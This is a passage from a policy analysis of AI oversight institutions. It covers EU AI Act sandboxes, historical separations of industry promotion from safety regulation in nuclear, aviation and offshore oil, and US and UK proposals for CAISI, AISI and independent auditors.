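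The Omnibus strengthened protection in some ways. It introduced new bans, allowed more companies to use sensitive data to look for discrimination, and gave the AI Office detailed inspection powers. Legislators who wanted to help industry were evidently still willing to restrict products when the harm was easy to see, as with the ban on sexual images, which followed a public scandal. Bias in hiring tools is harder to see because the applicants it harms rarely know about it.

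### Sandboxes and enforcement by late 2026

Most countries still had time before the deadline to set up a sandbox. Spain established a pilot by royal decree in November 2023, before the AI Act became law, and in April 2025 the government selected 12 high-risk systems for it. Participants worked with officials and advisers on meeting the Act's future requirements, and Spain's AI supervisory agency later drew on the pilot to publish guidance for other firms. Denmark opened an AI sandbox in 2024, at first for questions about data protection law.

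Spain's pilot is some evidence that sandboxes can help regulators learn, since firms outside the pilot can use the guidance too. It had no comparison group, so it doesn't show whether taking part made the 12 systems safer. It also can't show how the protection from fines affects enforcement, because the high-risk rules did not yet apply.

Enforcement of the Act has only partly begun. Its first bans, such as those on manipulative AI and social scoring, took effect in February 2025. Since August 2025, authorities have been able to fine companies that breach them, in countries that have appointed an authority. The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026. By late November, the AI Office had held that power for less than four months, which is too short to tell leniency from the normal pace of an investigation.

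The high-risk rules don't yet apply, so no authority can have fined anyone under them. The first useful evidence on those rules will probably come in 2028 or later, when market surveillance authorities start to deal with products that have been through a sandbox.

### What financial sandboxes have shown

The best evidence on what participants gain comes from the first financial sandbox, which Britain's FCA opened in 2016. *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024) found that firms raised 15% more capital after entering. Their probability of raising capital rose by 50%, so a 10% chance would become 15%. They were also more likely to survive and obtain patents.

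The FCA may have chosen firms that were going to succeed anyway, so simply comparing them with other start-ups would be misleading. Because the FCA admitted firms in groups at different times, the economists instead used later entrants to estimate what would have happened to earlier ones without the sandbox. The FCA chose both groups, so they should be more alike. An earlier version, *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox*, reports similar results from this method and from a comparison with firms that never entered. Some doubt remains because the most promising firms may have entered first.

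The earlier version gives two likely explanations: investors knew more about firms that a regulator had examined, and those firms faced lower regulatory costs or less uncertainty. Both could also apply to the Dutch start-up. But if investors treat a place in a sandbox as a seal of approval, the authority has more to lose by admitting it was wrong, and the start-up has a reason to overstate the exit report's significance in its advertising.

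According to *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (2020), one purpose of such sandboxes was to help firms raise money, so the study is a fair test of whether they promote innovation. It does not test whether they protect customers, because a firm can raise money, survive and obtain patents while selling a harmful product. To test protection, researchers would need to compare customer losses, complaints or later breaches of the law at sandbox firms with those at similar firms outside the sandbox.

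For AI, this would take many more systems than the 12 in Spain's sandbox. If one in ten hiring tools outside sandboxes seriously discriminated, and sandboxes halved that rate, researchers would need about 435 tools in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. If all 27 member states ran a sandbox as large as Spain's, they would have only 324 systems after one round. The Commission would therefore have to combine several years of results and ask every country to measure discrimination in the same way.

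### Whether learning outweighs leniency

*AI regulatory sandboxes* (European Parliament Think Tank, 2026) describes three possible benefits of sandboxes: better policies, AI products that comply with the law, and safer products for consumers. It also reports a World Bank warning, based on financial sandboxes, that extra administrative work and a lack of resources could outweigh the benefits. *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) identifies related problems for governments in building enough capacity, coordinating authorities and making sandboxes attractive to firms.

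Because entry to a regulatory sandbox is voluntary, officials who need participants have a reason to be generous with advice and gentle with criticism. The most careful firms may also be the most likely to apply. The regulator's engineers would then spend their time on the products that need it least, and nobody would inspect the rest.

A sandbox can still protect the public even if it makes officials more lenient afterwards. Suppose it catches a share c of the serious flaws that firms would otherwise have missed. Market surveillance normally catches a share s of the flaws in products on sale, but only a smaller share t when the product has a favourable exit report. The sandbox reduces the number of flaws that nobody catches if

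(1 − c)(1 − t) < 1 − s

| Flaws surveillance normally catches (s) | Flaws it catches after a sandbox (t) | Share the sandbox must catch (c) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15% | More than 18% |
| 50% | 25% | More than 33% |
| 80% | 40% | More than 67% |

In each row, the exit report makes surveillance half as effective. When surveillance is already weak, halving it loses little, so even a mediocre sandbox helps, but a sandbox has to be very good to make up for the leniency when surveillance is strong. The numbers are invented, and they leave out one advantage of sandboxes, that a flaw caught before sale has harmed fewer people.

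The comparison suggests that sandboxes are most useful for products such as hiring tools, which would otherwise reach the market without any outside examination. It also suggests assigning market surveillance to officials who did not run the sandbox. They could read the exit report without having to defend it, and t would probably stay closer to s.

### Competition between countries

EU law could also draw firms to the most lenient sandbox. Article 58 says that participation must have the same legal effects across the EU, so a firm that gets a favourable exit report in one country can use it in the others. The start-up could pass over the Dutch sandbox for one in another country with quicker entry and easier questions. Governments that want to attract AI companies have a reason to offer both, while people in all 27 countries bear the risk.

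American lenders can switch supervisors, and this gives some reason to worry that EU authorities may be lenient to keep firms from leaving. EU authorities have less financial incentive to do so, because small firms use the sandboxes free of charge and an authority doesn't lose income when one goes elsewhere. But a country may still lose a promising employer, and American state examiners were most lenient when local jobs were at risk.

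Common EU rules on entry, testing and exit reports should narrow the differences between countries. Authorities in other countries can also act against an unsafe product on their own market. But officials in a small country may hesitate to contradict a larger country's exit report, particularly if they have no engineers to repeat the tests.

Anyone checking whether countries are competing in this way has to compare their sandbox reports. National authorities must publish annual reports on their sandboxes, or abstracts of them, including incidents and lessons learned. But the Commission can read an individual exit report only if the firm agrees, and the public can read it only if the authority agrees too. A firm that was examined leniently has no reason to agree, so reports on the most lenient examinations may be the hardest to obtain.

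## Whether separating promotion from protection would help

In nuclear power, aviation and offshore oil, governments have tried taking the job of promoting the industry away from the body that protects the public, usually after an accident. Assigning different officials to run an AI sandbox and to inspect the products that leave it would apply the same remedy on a smaller scale.

### Four separations

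By the early 1970s, critics of the US Atomic Energy Commission argued that it couldn't license reactors strictly while also trying to get more of them built. Some of their best evidence came from hearings that began in 1972 on emergency cooling systems. Engineers from the commission's staff and laboratories testified that they doubted the systems would work in a serious accident, although the commission was licensing reactors that relied on them. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission. It gave licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and research and weapons production to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy.

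The NRC opened in January 1975 with largely the same regulatory staff. Four years later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, in the most serious accident at an American commercial nuclear plant. In 1977, a valve had stuck open at a similar reactor in Ohio, and operators there had mistakenly cut back the emergency cooling water, as the Three Mile Island operators later did. NRC staff knew about the Ohio event but had not made sure that other plants learned from it. The presidential commission on the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, found that some of the old promotional attitude had survived the split, which suggests that officials can keep their habits after losing the mandate that encouraged them.

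The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) used to be responsible for both promoting civil aviation and keeping it safe. In May 1996 a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida after a fire in its cargo hold, killing all 110 people on board. The Transportation Secretary assured the public that the airline was safe, but the FAA grounded it five weeks later. That October, Congress removed the FAA's duty to promote aviation and made safety the agency's highest priority.

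Congress changed little else. In the report accompanying the law, legislators wrote that they did not expect the FAA to alter its organisation or functions, and that they wanted to address a public perception of conflict. This makes the FAA the closest of the four cases to a test of changing the mandate alone. US airlines became much safer over the following decade, but the new wording may have contributed little, because the FAA and the industry had also started a joint programme to find and fix the most common causes of fatal crashes.

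It is also unclear whether the promotional task contributed to the ValuJet crash. After a 1988 fire in a cargo hold, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but can't regulate airlines, had recommended smoke detectors in holds of that type. The FAA refused to require them because it thought they would cost more than they were worth. A regulator with no promotional task could have made the same calculation, though it might have given less weight to the airlines' costs.

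After the 2010 Gulf oil spill, the US Interior Secretary broke up the Minerals Management Service, saying that its missions conflicted. Carrigan later found this explanation only partly convincing. Revenue collection moved to a separate office in October 2010. A year later, one new bureau took over leasing and another took over safety, both of which a single division had handled.

The Interior Department also hired more inspectors and wrote stricter rules. But in 2016 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditors, reported that the safety bureau was still using investigation and enforcement procedures from before the spill. Both bureaus answered to the same Interior Secretary. In 2019, under a president who wanted more drilling, the department relaxed some of the well safety rules it had adopted three years earlier.

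Japan separated promotion from protection most thoroughly. Before the Fukushima disaster of March 2011, its nuclear safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. A parliamentary investigation commission concluded that the agency and the plant's operator had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the site could cut off all electricity. The agency had not made the operator fix the problem. In September 2012 the government replaced the agency with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, an independent commission attached to the environment ministry.

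The new authority issued stricter standards in 2013 and required reactors to meet them before restarting. It first refused a restart under those standards in November 2024, because an active fault might lie beneath the reactor, at Tsuruga. Many of the authority's first staff came from the old agency, so new people don't fully explain its strictness. But the split came with new rules and powers and followed a disaster that had turned much of the public against nuclear power. Any of these could have made the same officials stricter.

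### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA had not been responsible for promoting aviation for more than 20 years when it certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading caused flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had made the software more powerful during development, and key FAA engineers did not understand how much it had changed.

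The FAA relied on Boeing employees to check parts of the aircraft on its behalf. This gave it expertise that it would have struggled to afford, but the employees depended on Boeing for their pay and careers. A committee of the House of Representatives found in 2020 that some of them had not told the FAA about problems they knew of, and that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own engineers in Boeing's favour. This conflict of interest in the FAA's delegated work remained after Congress removed another from the agency's mandate in 1996.

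Pressure to help the industry had also continued without the mandate. In October 2018, a few weeks before the first crash, Congress passed a law encouraging the FAA to delegate more. After the crashes, Congress tightened the rules on delegation. A December 2020 law gave the FAA more control over manufacturers' employees who work on its behalf and prohibited the manufacturers from interfering with that work.

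### A regulator accused of too much caution

By the 2020s, the NRC's critics complained that its reviews were slow and expensive, the opposite of the criticism of its predecessor. An executive order of May 2025 stated that between 1954 and 1978 the US had authorised 133 reactors that were later completed, and that only two of those authorised after 1978 had entered commercial operation.

The comparison exaggerates the NRC's responsibility. Utilities cancelled many reactors in the 1970s and 1980s because electricity demand grew more slowly than they had expected and borrowing became expensive. Still, the NRC's experience fits the argument that officials who are held accountable only for accidents have little reason to consider the harm caused by delay.

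Politicians responded by giving promotion some weight again. The 2024 ADVANCE Act, meant to speed up nuclear development, required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not "unnecessarily limit" the benefits of nuclear energy. In May 2025 Trump went further, ordering the NRC to consider nuclear power's economic and national security benefits and to decide on new reactors within 18 months. The next month he removed an NRC commissioner, Christopher Hanson, before Hanson's term ended. The NRC remained a separate agency throughout, but separation did not stop politicians from changing what its officials had to consider.

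### American proposals for CAISI

The bill that had advanced furthest by late 2026, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write CAISI into law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). It would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, twice the center's current allocation. Its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and offered an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the center needed.

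Michael Kratsios, one of the White House officials invited to help manage the center, also supported more money for it. He told the committee in July that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources", as reported in FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He said the government struggled to recruit testers who could earn far more at private companies.

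The bill would make it harder for a future administration to abolish the center, but it would leave promotion and protection together, as the proposed name suggests. According to Transformer, it also orders a study of whether CAISI should move from NIST to another part of the Commerce Department or become a standalone agency within the department.

The Future of AI Innovation Act, which four senators from both parties introduced in February 2026, would also write CAISI into law. According to MeriTalk, the bill combines tests and safeguards against misuse with prize competitions and public datasets for AI developers. It would have the Government Accountability Office look for federal rules that hinder innovation. Giving that job to the GAO is sensible, because CAISI's staff would not have to argue against regulation while looking for dangers. The Senate's commerce committee approved an earlier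 version in 2024, but Congress never passed it.

The draft Great American AI Act is more ambitious. Transformer reports that it would move CAISI out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, authorise $100 million for it, and have it license the private organisations that audit AI developers. A developer would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations.

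Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the 269-page draft in June 2026 and then split it into separate bills to avoid sending it through as many as eight committees, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The rules for the most powerful models became the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July. None of the bills the Science Committee approved had reached the House floor by mid-September.

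By the end of November, House Republicans had little time left to pass the summer's AI legislation, which included $100 million a year for CAISI. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported that they still hoped to pass it before the new Congress met on 3 January 2027, when unpassed bills would lapse and have to be reintroduced. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats had won both chambers and that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might proceed without Obernolte. She released an outline on 19 November but not the full text (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

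Moving CAISI from NIST to another part of the Commerce Department would probably change little. The Commerce Secretary set CAISI's promotional tasks, and White House officials stopped its reports. They would still have authority over the center.

Some members of Congress have discussed moving CAISI out of the Department of Commerce, because Commerce exists to create the conditions for economic growth. They have considered the Departments of Energy, War and State, but those departments have their own interests. For example, the Department of Energy has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, and the Department of War wants to use AI. Moving CAISI to either of these two might still help it get expertise in nuclear or military risks, but a move is unlikely soon, according to Transformer.

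As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue an emergency order to suspend a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). If CAISI stayed in the Commerce Department, the Secretary, who also promotes the industry, would decide whether to act on its findings. If only CAISI left, the Secretary would keep the power but lose the staff who understand the danger. Congress would have to move CAISI and the emergency power together to separate both from promotion.

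An independent agency could have both. Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat elected to the Senate in November, has proposed one for AI safety. A bill introduced in September by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency existed to protect the public. Neither proposal had become law, and the president could veto either one.

### Who should choose the auditors

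The 737 MAX suggests that the choice of auditor may matter more than CAISI's place in the government. Developers already use independent evaluation firms, but they can limit the firms' access or stop using them (Associated Press, *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, 2026). Licensing auditors would help exclude incompetent ones, but it would not stop a developer from choosing the most agreeable of the competent ones.

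The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that a federal body accredit auditors and assign them to developers, with participating companies paying fees to support the system. Because the body would assign the auditors, an auditor who found a serious flaw would have less reason to fear losing the next contract. Joining would be voluntary, however, so the developers with the most to hide could stay out unless Congress made participation compulsory.

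### British proposals for an independent institute or regulator

The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (September 2024) recommended making AISI an arm's-length body, which the government funds but does not run from day to day. AISI would have its own statute and limited political control, but no regulatory powers, because the think tank feared that companies would trust a regulator less. The paper gives the National Data Guardian as a model. This official advises on health data and is legally independent of the health department, while the ICO can punish companies.

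The paper also cites the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation as a warning. The government had intended to make the centre independent but never did, and the think tank thought this had made it less effective.

The same could happen to AISI. When AISI was still called the AI Safety Institute, the government told a parliamentary committee that it would give the institute a statutory footing and consult on binding rules for the most powerful models (SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*). By the end of November 2026, AISI still had no statutory footing.

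ControlAI, a campaign group, wants AISI to become an independent regulator that can enforce safety standards, but its proposal would have kept AISI under the department that was then promoting AI. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) proposes a flexible regulator for the most advanced AI development, which would work from broad principles.

Ministers had not committed to either version by late 2026. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in October that the government would "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute replied that his plans contained no new regulatory power, timetable or obligation on developers, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

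In November, Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including the lack of powers to demand access to models and to halt their deployment. It pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when AISI and a developer disagree about whether a model is safe. The government normally has two months to respond to such a report.

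The think tank and the campaigners disagree about whether one body should both test and enforce. Parliament could compromise by creating a regulator that requires access and acts on the results, while AISI does the testing. Developers would still know that a bad result could lead to a ban, so they might be less open than they are when testing is purely voluntary.

American aviation already has a similar division. Congress made the National Transportation Safety Board fully independent of the Transportation Department in the mid-1970s so that it could criticise the department's agencies. The board investigates and publishes recommendations. The FAA must respond to them but can reject them, as it did over smoke detectors before the ValuJet crash. Similarly, an AI regulator could still reject AISI's advice even if it had to publish its reasons.

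### What separation can cost

Separating promotion from protection can leave the experts with the promotional agency. When Congress divided the Atomic Energy Commission, the national laboratories went to the promotional agency, and the NRC had to pay them for much of its safety research. AI testers are scarcer than nuclear engineers were, and CAISI and AISI would lose a good deal if Congress or Parliament divided their staff between two bodies. Obernolte thought even the existing CAISI bill was too restrictive. He proposed removing its cap on how many critical technical experts the center could hire, but withdrew that amendment too.

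A purely protective body may also lose political support. An institute with no connection to economic growth couldn't use the British ministers' argument that AI security encourages investment. It would have to base its funding requests on the risk of disasters that had not happened.

Separation can also make the promoter more dangerous. The agency that inherited nuclear weapons production in 1975 remained responsible for safety at its own plants. After years of contamination and safety problems, Congress created an outside board in 1988 to oversee them. The split did not create the problem, because the plants had also policed themselves before it. But it moved the government's civilian reactor regulators to the NRC, which had no authority over most of the plants.

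Britain took a similar risk when it moved AISI and the Sovereign AI unit to different parts of government. If the Sovereign AI unit negotiates a deal that puts a poorly tested model into public services, AISI's engineers are no longer in the same department to object. Ministers could require the unit to get AISI's written advice before signing.

Small losses at other steps can cancel the benefit of more candid reporting. In the earlier illustration of how testing leads to a fix, suppose separation raises the chance that officials report a danger from 70% to 90%. The chance of a fix then rises from 14% to 18%. But if separation also lowers the chances of access, detection and action by a tenth each, the chance of a fix falls to about 13%, slightly below the original 14%.

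### Five safeguards compared

Moving an overseer into a new agency is one of several ways to protect it. The table compares five safeguards by the effect they would likely have had in cases where something went wrong. These are judgements about what might have happened, and the FSA and MMS entries are especially uncertain.

| Safeguard | Where it could have helped | Where it failed or would probably have failed |
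|---|---|---|
| Ranked objectives, with protection first | The FSA could have told ministers that sound banks came before London's competitiveness | The 737 MAX, because safety was already the FAA's highest priority |
| Separate units in one body | The MMS, where one division handled both leasing and safety | The Atomic Energy Commission, whose regulatory staff had been separate since 1961 but answered to the same commissioners |
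| A separate agency | Japan, where the safety agency belonged to the ministry promoting nuclear power | CAISI's reports, which White House officials stopped |
| A duty to publish | CAISI's reports, and the tsunami risk at Fukushima | The 737 MAX, because key FAA engineers did not understand what Boeing had changed |
| Fixed terms and protected funding | CAISI, which lost a director after four days, and the MMS, whose offshore budget Congress cut before the spill | The NRC, where the president removed a commissioner before his term ended |

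Ranking protection above promotion is the easiest safeguard to adopt, and either of the bills to put CAISI into law could include it. The ranking gives officials a reason to put protection first when a minister asks them to think of growth. It does not help when everyone sincerely believes a product is safe, as most financial experts did before the 2008 crisis.

Putting promotion and protection in separate units can stop one from taking all the staff and attention, but it does little to reduce pressure from a shared superior, such as the minister who used to oversee both AISI and the Sovereign AI unit.

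A separate agency reduces that pressure if its new superiors don't share the promoter's aims. This is why Japan's reform looks more substantial than the division of the MMS, where the two new bureaus still had the same Secretary. Making CAISI a separate agency outside the Commerce Department would also do more than moving it within the department. The president would still have authority over it, though, and could take a close interest in its reports.

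A duty to publish would address the clearest failure at CAISI. Congress could require the center to publish each model assessment within a fixed period and to give congressional committees any part it withheld for security reasons. The director, not a minister, would decide what to withhold. Other American safety bodies already work openly. The Associated Press notes that government researchers crash cars into walls, share the results with the public and set national safety standards.

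The duty creates a problem for a body that depends on voluntary access, because a developer that fears a bad report can withhold an unreleased model. A carmaker, by contrast, can't stop the government from buying one of its cars and crash-testing it. The duty would be safest to apply to models already on sale or free to download. For unreleased models, legislators would have to combine it with a legal right of access.

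Neither a duty to publish nor a separate British agency would have prevented AISI's temporary loss of access in September 2026, because the US government had requested it. The British government needed an agreement with Washington more than a reorganisation at home.

Recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the protection that fixed terms provide in the United States. *Slaughter*, one of the decisions the Federation of American Scientists cites, arose after the president removed a member of the Federal Trade Commission. Britain's Parliament could still give AISI's directors fixed terms and require ministers to publish their reasons for removing them.

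Protected funding needs a source that doesn't reward leniency, unlike the fees at the Office of Thrift Supervision, which could. The Tony Blair Institute suggests exploring industry contributions to AI testing. A compulsory levy would be safer than voluntary fees if a developer owed the same amount whatever the testers found and could not avoid it by choosing a different overseer.
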